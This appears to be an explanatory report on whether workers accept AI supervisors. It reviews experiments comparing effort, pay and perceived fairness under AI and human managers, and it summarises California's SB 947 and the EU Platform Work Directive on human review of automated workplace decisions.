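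The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The result for serious work was about 26 times as likely if the kind of manager made no difference as if it did. This is better evidence than a non-significant result alone, but the number depends on how large a difference the alternative hypothesis assumes. The data are strong evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence against a drop of two or three points.

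The task was also very different from a job. It took 15 minutes, involved one decision and had $1.30 at stake. The "human manager" was a researcher the workers never met, who applied the same fixed criteria as the algorithm, including how people responded to the statement "I can count from one to twenty-five". This setup made the comparison fair, but it removed most of what people might miss about a human boss, such as knowing that a worker's child is ill. Mechanical Turk workers are also used to getting their work from a website.

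However, some short experiments do find an effect. In Schlund and Zitek's short sessions, participants came up with fewer ideas after a supposed AI had monitored them.

### Lower pay without protest

Dong and colleagues built a factory in the video game Minecraft for their 2025 experiment to create something more like a workplace. They recruited 382 players as workers and asked each to make an iron pickaxe, which involves gathering materials and making simpler tools first. The workers had three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated them as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

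The researchers randomly assigned each worker one of four types of manager. The first was a human player who had done well in training. The second was also human, but saw an AI's recommendation before giving a rating. The third was a rule-based AI that used principles defined by people to rate workers on how quickly they progressed towards the pickaxe. The fourth was an AI that had learned from ratings that online workers gave to videos of people playing. Workers with either AI manager saw a robot with the label "Your manager is an AI program", which is close to Quinnipiac's wording.

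| Source of the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human manager with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Video-trained AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| Workers' own view of their skill | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents (calculated) |

The rule-based AI paid workers about 40% less than the human managers did, but the workers didn't feel less fairly treated and their motivation didn't fall significantly. The video-trained AI paid about 60% less, and its workers felt less fairly treated and became less motivated.

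The researchers think the explanation is how people take bad news. Under a human manager, workers thought a rating was much less fair if it was lower than the one they had given themselves. Under the rule-based AI, this effect was less than half as large. People may take a low rating from a human as a sign of disrespect and the same rating from an AI as a measurement. When a human gave ratings with AI advice, workers reacted much as they did to other human managers, which fits this explanation because they saw only the human.

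The 40% is the difference in pay between workers under the AI and workers under a human. Nobody took a pay cut, and workers couldn't talk to each other, so those under the AI had no way of knowing they earned less. The rule-based AI gave the lowest rating to 11% of attempts, compared with 23% for the human managers, but it paid less because it almost never gave the highest. The human managers were probably generous because the researchers paid the wages and managers earned a fixed 50 cents a round whatever ratings they gave.

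The amounts were also small. Including the $7.80 everyone received for taking part, a typical worker made about $8.67 over three rounds under a human and $8.34 under the rule-based AI, a difference of about 4%. People may well accept that more calmly than a 40% cut in salary.

The finding on motivation is less certain than the one on pay. On the researchers' scale, the rule-based AI changed motivation by −0.07 (likely range −0.20 to 0.05), and the video-trained AI changed it by −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01). These ranges overlap so much that the rule-based AI may have lowered motivation as much as the video-trained one. The workers were also mostly young men who play Minecraft, and the experiment lasted about 40 minutes.

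The researchers write that their results "are not good news" and warn of "silent exploitation", in which workers accept lower ratings and lower pay because an AI seems impartial. Workers' anger limits how much human managers can underpay them. If an AI provokes less anger, employers lose a reason to stop. The researchers therefore want auditors to check whether such systems suppress workers' normal reactions, as well as whether the systems are accurate.

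The experiment supports the part of this warning about workers, but only for one of the two AIs, and it provides no evidence on how employers would behave. If the researchers are right, workers may stay calm under an AI manager even when it treats them badly, so good morale in other experiments is less reassuring. Some people who refuse an AI supervisor in advance may be protecting themselves from treatment they wouldn't object to once they worked under one.

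### When people do less for an AI

People can also respond to an AI by quietly working less. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 2,280 Americans whether they would spend a few minutes on a good cause. The 1,491 who agreed wrote messages asking for donations to a food bank. The researchers told some that a group of people would judge their message and others that an AI would. In each group, some volunteers could earn a cent for each point their message scored out of 100, plus $10 if it was one of the 20 best.

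The researchers secretly timed how long the volunteers spent writing, which averaged about five minutes. Overall, volunteers wrote for 7 seconds less under the AI when there was no performance pay and 23 seconds less when there was, but chance could explain either difference. The researchers had also planned in advance to look separately at volunteers who thought food shortages were a lower priority. These less committed volunteers wrote for 36 to 40 seconds less under the AI, a drop of 11% to 14% by the researchers' estimate. The margin of error is about 30 seconds, so the true drop could be much smaller. The AI had no detectable effect on the more committed volunteers.

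This may help explain why the personality-test experiment found no effect. If an AI manager puts off only the less committed workers, averaging over all workers can hide the effect, as it largely did here.

Performance pay made people write for longer overall, but the less committed still wrote for about 40 seconds less under the AI than under human judges with the same pay. Volunteers who were told that the AI would look for sympathetic and relatable messages believed it, but they didn't trust the AI more or work harder. Volunteers who often used AI thought it was a somewhat better judge than other volunteers did, but they put in no more effort for it.

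The volunteers rated the AI as less fair and less transparent than human judges, and above all as worse at recognising an effective message. The researchers conclude that doubt about the AI's competence was the main reason for the drop in effort. This doubt was the most important of the three attitudes they measured, but it accounted for only about a quarter of the drop among the less committed volunteers, roughly 10 seconds out of 41. The rest is unexplained, though some volunteers may have found it pointless to write a moving message for a machine.

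In the UK survey, by contrast, opposition to AI managers had little to do with doubts about their competence. The two results may be compatible, since someone whose writing is about to be scored has good reason to care whether the judge can recognise good writing, while someone thinking about a boss may care more about respect and the chance to appeal.

The researchers used GPT-4, now a very old model, but volunteers knew only that the judge was "an AI algorithm". A better model wouldn't have changed their behaviour unless they had heard it was better and believed it.

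Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, found a similar loss of effort in a game with 254 pairs of players. A worker decided how many of 120 points to give to a manager, who received double that amount. Workers who gave enough got a 120-point bonus. In one version, the manager saw what the worker had given and then decided how much was enough. In the automated version, the manager had to set the amount beforehand. Workers gave about 11 points less in the automated version, even though they rated the two processes as about equally fair and trustworthy.

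No AI took part in this game, and a human set the target in both versions. So the result covers only one possible feature of an AI supervisor, applying a rule without exceptions. It's still a reason for caution about the other experiments, because workers who call a process fair don't necessarily work as hard under it.

Praise may also mean less when it comes from an AI. According to Abel and colleagues, Margalit and Raviv (2024) found that positive feedback motivated people less when it came from an AI manager than when it came from a human. Strobel describes a laboratory experiment in which Corgnet (2023) had either a human or an algorithm choose which of two workers to dismiss. Workers reacted less badly to dismissals by the algorithm. But those who kept their jobs generally performed better if a human had chosen them, although for most tasks the difference could have been due to chance.

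Together with the Minecraft results, this suggests that people take an AI's verdict less personally, whether it is good or bad. An employer that replaces a manager with an AI might then get fewer complaints but also less enthusiasm. One result from Abel and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern. A week after writing their messages, volunteers learned how they had done and could write a campaign slogan for no pay. Among those without performance pay who got bad news, people judged by the AI spent about 13 seconds less on the slogan than people judged by humans, out of roughly a minute. The difference was borderline statistically significant.

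### Experiments in real workplaces

Evidence from ordinary employees is more realistic but older, and it mostly concerns an AI that does one part of a manager's job. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) studied 265 new employees of a financial services company who called borrowers with overdue loans. For a month, each employee received a daily email that listed mistakes in the previous day's calls and suggested better things to say. An AI produced the feedback for about half of them, and experienced managers produced it for the rest. The company also told about half of each group that the feedback came from an AI and the others that it came from a manager, whether or not this was true.

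| Average amount collected per day (local currency) | Employees believed an AI wrote it | Employees believed a manager wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager wrote the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

The AI found more than twice as many mistakes per email as the managers did, even though both reviewed five calls per employee each day. Employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more money than those who received the managers' feedback. But employees who believed the feedback came from an AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. They trusted the feedback less and worried more about AI taking their jobs.

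An employer that tells its staff where their feedback comes from can achieve only two of the four results in the table. Employees who knew their feedback came from AI collected about 7% more than employees who knew theirs came from a manager. So this company still gained from using AI openly, but dislike of AI reduced the possible gain by nearly half.

The AI in this experiment was more of a coach than a boss, since the human resources department made all decisions about promotion and dismissal. Schlund and Zitek found that people seem to mind an algorithm less when it gives them feedback to help them improve. The employees were also about 20 years old on average and still on probation, so they had strong reasons to follow advice from anyone. Disclosure did less harm among those who had been at the company longer.

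In another field experiment, Qin, Jia and colleagues had either an AI or human managers evaluate employees' performance (*Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Employees considered the AI fairer and more accurate than the average human manager. In contrast, Lee's participants imagined that an algorithm would evaluate a call-centre worker much less fairly than a manager would.

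The kind of work is probably part of the explanation. The employees' evaluations were structured and used a lot of data, so an AI had plenty to count. The employees also compared the AI with managers they knew, some of whom were presumably unfair, while Lee's participants had to imagine a manager and may have pictured a good one. The comparison was also with the average manager, so employees with a particularly fair boss might still have lost out by switching to the AI.

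Task assignment is closer to what Quinnipiac asked about. Bai and colleagues ran field experiments on it in warehouses around 2020, and Tong and colleagues report that having AI assign tasks made the workers more efficient. Strobel cites the same research as evidence that people can see algorithms as fairer than humans at assigning work, because an algorithm has no favourites. These results suggest that some people might tolerate, or even prefer, an AI that assigns their tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how people would respond to one that is also their direct boss.

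Abel and colleagues cite research by Granulo and colleagues (2024), who found that people managed by algorithms were less helpful to their colleagues. In one experiment, people wrote marketing slogans under an algorithm or a person and could then advise others on the task. Those under the algorithm wrote slogans that were about as good, but they gave about 20% less advice and their advice was worse, so companies that measured only the slogans would have missed the drop in helpfulness.

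### Putting up with an AI manager and choosing one

In all these experiments, participants had agreed to the work before an AI judged or directed them. Abel and colleagues' volunteers offered to help before they knew who would evaluate their messages. The debt collectors had joined the company an average of three months earlier. Quinnipiac asked about an earlier stage, when a person can still turn the job down.

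People often work well under conditions they would never have chosen. Someone who would turn down a job with a two-hour commute may still be punctual and hard-working after their office moves two hours away. Their good work doesn't show that they like the commute or were wrong to want to avoid it. Similarly, a person could tell Quinnipiac that they were unwilling to have an AI supervisor, then perform as well as before when given one, which would be consistent with both the poll and the experiments.

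The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the 80% would rather have a human boss. Most of them measured effort, output or fairness, and none gave people a real choice between two jobs. In the closest one, the personality-test experiment, workers with an algorithm were about as willing to stay with it as workers with a researcher were to stay with the researcher, but they were considering another short test rather than a job.

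Some people in the experiments worked less under an AI manager, but the losses were modest and often limited to certain groups. In the debt-collection experiment, the AI's better feedback more than made up for them. These results challenge a prediction many people might make from the poll, that workers would resent an AI supervisor from the start and do worse work for it. The 80% is therefore not a sound basis for concluding that AI supervision would fail because workers wouldn't cooperate.

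Random assignment also differs from the way people find jobs. An employer that openly advertised an AI supervisor might recruit mainly from the 15% who were willing, and its employees could be happier with the AI than a random group would be. If an employer replaced its existing managers with AI, most of the staff would probably come from the 80% who were unwilling.

The experiments were also short. The longest one with detailed results lasted a month, and the others took less than an hour, apart from short follow-ups a day or a week later. People may adapt to an AI manager over time, as Dong and colleagues expect, but some problems may also build up slowly. Parker and Parent-Rocheleau (2021), in *Three ways 'algorithmic management' makes work more stressful and less satisfying*, reviewed 45 studies and concluded that people hate working under algorithms, perhaps even more than they hate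 working for annoying people. Their review is now old, and they note that such management is most common in gig work, such as driving for Uber, where pay and job security can be poor for other reasons.

More recent evidence suggests that people may underestimate how lonely it would be to have an AI boss, even if they overestimate how much it would annoy them. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers whose tasks came from an AI said that others tended to presume the AI was right, and that they had fewer chances to ask questions, negotiate exceptions or learn how things were done. "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers," one participant said. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common the experience is. But a 15-minute test under a researcher whom participants never met couldn't have revealed this loss, because they had no relationship with the researcher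 in the first place.

### What would people pay to have a human boss?

Choice experiments, which economists use to study preferences, come closer to real decisions than asking people whether they are willing. Participants choose between jobs that differ in pay and in some other feature. If half of them would accept an AI supervisor for an extra 5% in wages, a human boss is worth about 5% of wages to the typical person. No published experiment seems to have done this for AI supervisors.

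The Minecraft experiment doesn't measure such a price, despite its 40% difference in pay. The researchers assigned the managers, so no worker gave up pay to get one manager rather than another.

The closest research with real money at stake is about recruiters. In *OK Computer* (2022), Fumagalli and colleagues ran two experiments to measure how much online workers would pay for a human or an algorithm to evaluate them. According to Strobel's summary, workers thought that human recruiters made more errors and were more biased, and that algorithms focused more on performance. They had no clear preference overall, but those who wanted a human and got an algorithm lost more, by their own valuation, than those who wanted an algorithm and got a human.

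A recruiter makes one decision, while a supervisor makes decisions every day, so people might give up much more to have a human supervisor than a human recruiter. If people who prefer human supervisors feel more strongly than those who prefer AI ones, counting each group would understate the total loss from giving everyone an AI supervisor.

*Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults to imagine a 40-year-old assembly-line worker whose company was introducing a new safety system. Human supervisors, an AI or both together would watch for hazards and tell workers when to take a break. People expected the worker to be slightly less satisfied with the AI than with human supervisors, and adding humans to the AI made little difference. They also expected the AI to be just as effective but to respect workers' privacy and dignity less.

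But an AI supervisor didn't significantly change the monthly wage that people considered appropriate for the worker, which averaged about €2,800. Given the margin of error, any extra pay they wanted to make up for it was at most about €15 a month. They chose a slightly lower wage for workers under the combined system than for those under human supervisors.

This may mean that people attach little monetary value to human supervision. However, the AI in the study only monitored safety, and respondents chose from pay bands €500 wide, which could miss small differences. Nikolova asked what pay was appropriate for someone else, and people can think €2,800 is a fair wage for an imaginary factory worker under an AI but still want far more to take the job themselves.

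## Can workers refuse an AI supervisor?

Poll respondents could reject an AI supervisor without consequence, but at work, employers usually decide how to manage people and seldom ask them first. A worker who doesn't want an AI supervisor can decline the job, quit, bargain through a union or seek help from the law. In the March poll, 74% of respondents thought the government did too little to regulate AI. The few existing laws mostly cover dismissal and discipline, and almost none gives anyone a right to a human boss.

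### Declining, quitting and bargaining

People can turn down a job under an AI supervisor only if they know about the AI before they start and can afford to wait for another offer. Quitting is harder because the worker loses a wage. In the United States, someone who quits without good cause usually can't claim unemployment benefits, and disliking a new AI supervisor probably wouldn't count as good cause.

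A union can negotiate over what software may do, including how it assigns tasks and sets schedules, but only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. In 2025, a California law known as AB 1340 let rideshare drivers unionise and bargain as independent contractors. *SB 947* (2026), by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, quotes a letter in which Uber and Lyft wrote that the law requires negotiation over deactivation (locking a driver out of the app) and appeals. Deactivation is much like being fired, so a union could try to ensure that a human makes that decision, but it could hardly get rid of the app, because the companies use it to run their business.

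### Notice, explanation, review and a human boss

Suppose a supermarket's software stops giving a cashier Saturday shifts. Four protections that people often confuse might help her. The table lists them and shows how far two laws provide each one: SB 947, a California law that takes effect in July 2027, and the Platform Work Directive, an EU law for people who find work through apps.

| Protection | What it would mean for the cashier | SB 947 | Platform Work Directive |
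|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | She learns that software draws up the rota | Only after discipline or dismissal | Yes |
| Explanation | She learns why she lost her Saturdays | A description of her own data, after discipline or dismissal | Yes |
| Human review | A person checks the decision and can reverse it | Before discipline or dismissal based mainly on software | For significant decisions |
| Human boss | A person draws up the rota and directs her work | No | No |

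An employer can provide one of these without the others. It could tell the cashier about the software but refuse to explain the rota, or have a manager review every rota without telling the cashier that software was involved.

The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* came closer than any other American document to a right to a human boss. As quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), it proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems "in favor of a human alternative, where appropriate". But the blueprint was guidance that workers couldn't enforce. California's legislature adopted its principles in 2023, but only in a resolution.

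### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

California came close to requiring notice of AI supervision in 2025. That September, both houses passed SB 7, a bill by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), it covered "automated decision systems", meaning software that uses AI, statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation that helps people make decisions or replaces their judgement.

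Employers would have had to give workers written notice at least 30 days before first using such a system for decisions about matters such as pay, schedules or tasks. The requirement would have covered both functions in Quinnipiac's question. But employers could have waited until 30 days after hiring to tell new workers, which is too late to help anyone who would have declined the job.

Human review was much narrower, applying only to discipline, dismissal and deactivation, so an AI could still have assigned every task and set every shift despite the bill's nickname.

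Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the bill's limits on customer ratings would take away a useful way for employers to reward good staff, and wanted to see how well the state's new privacy rules worked first. His first objection had some merit, because the bill's definition of covered tools was broad enough to include fairly simple scheduling software. The legislature didn't override the veto.

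McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. Successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators narrowed the bill by removing workers' right to sue, replacing "worker" with "employee" and dropping deactivation. The Assembly passed it 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, and Newsom signed it on 30 September.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
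| Notice before using the software | Yes | No |
| Discipline and dismissal | Software can't be the only basis, and a human reviews decisions based mainly on it | The same, but the employer can't use a result that the human fails to corroborate |
| Customer ratings | Can't be the only or main input | No specific limit |
| Access to data behind a decision | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
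| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets out what an employer must do if it relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone:

1. A human checks the software's result against the data behind it or against other evidence, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluations.
2. If the human can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.
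3. When the employer announces the decision, it tells the employee in writing that it relied mainly on software and that a human reviewed the result, and names someone to contact.
4. If the employee asks, the employer describes the data about them that the software used.

SB 947 therefore does not specifically address an AI that assigns tasks and sets schedules. Kobie (2026) points out in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* that Californians can still work for an AI boss, but will have more protection against being fired by one.

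Even that protection could be weak. The June version of the bill required an independent investigation, but the final law lets the reviewer use the same data as the software. If a faulty time clock recorded someone as late, the reviewer could check the clock's records and wrongly conclude that the person was late. Reviewers may also miss the software's mistakes, as the experiment by Wiles and colleagues on "AI employees" suggests.

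Employers might also claim that software was only one factor among several, which would free them from the duties of review and notice. The law makes this somewhat harder, because once there is proof in an enforcement case that the employer used software in the decision, the employer has to show either that it didn't rely mainly on the software or that it followed the rules. Employees can't bring such cases themselves, so they depend on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor.

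The Senate committee illustrated the need for SB 947 with a 2018 BBC story about a man named Diallo. His manager had lost his job and hadn't renewed Diallo's contract in the company's new computer system. The system treated Diallo as dismissed and cut off his access, and he was escorted out of the building. His new manager couldn't stop it, and the company took three weeks to work out what had happened. The case is a good argument for human review, but SB 947 might not have helped Diallo, because it covers software based on AI, statistics or data analysis, and this system seems to have followed a simple rule about expired contracts.

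### Employers' objections

A coalition of employers led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947, arguing that it would raise costs, expose small firms to lawsuits and regulate even low-risk software. The version before the Senate committee in April required an independent investigation by the employer whenever software "assisted" with a disciplinary decision. The coalition complained that this would apply whether the software accounted for 1% of the decision or 99%. It also feared that giving workers the evidence behind a decision could reveal confidential interviews, and that a ban on predicting behaviour would stop banks from using software to detect fraud.

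Cities and counties instead objected that their personnel and technology departments would have to spend time on data requests, and that their union contracts already let employees appeal personnel decisions.

Legislators accepted several of these points. The final law requires human review only when an employer relies mainly on software. It entitles employees to a description of their data rather than a copy, and it contains no general ban on predicting behaviour. The Chamber still opposed it because of compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) continued to describe the bill as regulating "low-risk applications".

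McNerney replied that SB 947 doesn't ban the software but ensures there is "a human in the loop". The unions that sponsored the bill cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers let the AI make final decisions without human input, which would be 12% of all the managers surveyed. ResumeBuilder is a résumé company, so its figures deserve the same caution as those from Resume Now. They also don't show how many of the decisions were dismissals.

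Employers' complaint about ordinary scheduling software was reasonable against SB 7 but is weak against SB 947. A shop could have an AI write its schedule every week without telling anyone. It would have to do more only if it disciplined or dismissed someone mainly because of the software's output, such as a poor attendance score. A careful employer would check the evidence before firing someone anyway. The cost will probably be modest, largely because the law doesn't regulate most of a supervisor's job.

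SB 947 also lets a union contract waive the bill's rules if the contract does so explicitly and "provides protection from algorithmic management", which the bill doesn't define. A union might give up the legal right to human review in return for limits on automated scheduling, which could be a good trade for workers who worry more about their hours than about being fired. Cities and counties also objected to this provision because they feared that hospitals would have to negotiate over essential software.

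### Other American rules

California already had several narrower rules when Newsom signed SB 947:

- Since 2021, the state has had a law on work quotas. Employers must describe each quota in writing when they hire someone, and can't enforce quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the bathroom.
- Since January 2023, the state's consumer privacy law has covered workers, who can ask to see, correct or delete data that their employer holds about them. The privacy agency finalised further rules on automated decisions in September 2025.
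- Since October 2025, rules from the state's Civil Rights Council have explained how discrimination law applies to AI in employment, according to MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation*.

Newsom signed other laws on AI at work in September 2026. One restricts software that infers workers' emotions, and another bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms. AB 2148 may come closest to a right to a human boss. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), it ensures that public school employees and contractors are people. This seems to rule out an AI principal, although a human principal could still use software to write the timetable.

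*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other state bans employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, though some regulate employers that rely mainly on it. There doesn't seem to be a federal right to a human supervisor, or a general one to human review of decisions about work. At the signing, Newsom criticised President Trump for not passing comprehensive AI regulation (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

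In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Berkeley, says there are "literally no rules of the road" for monitoring and algorithmic management. That is an exaggeration, given California's existing rules, but it's close to the truth for an American who mainly objects to an AI setting their hours.

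### The European Union

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than SB 947 but covers a smaller share of workers. It applies to people who work through digital platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, but not to a supermarket cashier with a computer-generated rota. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people covered at about 43 million.

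Under an EU directive, platform workers have a right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). These rights extend to the self-employed. An app can still assign deliveries, but Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close someone's account. This is stronger than California's rule, which lets software propose a dismissal and a human simply confirm it.

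The directive also presumes that a person is an employee if a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise, as Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains. So the more a company uses an app to direct someone's work, the harder it should be for the company to deny being an employer.

EU governments adopted the directive in October 2024, with only Germany abstaining, and had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. All but four of the 27 countries missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by the day before the deadline, and the fourth country appears to be Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About half of the other countries were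 still debating legislation at the start of December.

Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into law, so a courier in Milan may now have a right to human review that a courier in Budapest, working for the same kind of app, lacks. Countries that are late in passing the law risk fines, and unions warned that some planned to weaken their existing labour laws.

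The European Parliament can't propose EU laws itself, so in December 2025 it asked the European Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workers in general. Ordinary employees already have some protection under the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. The restriction probably covers an automated dismissal but not an unpopular weekly schedule.
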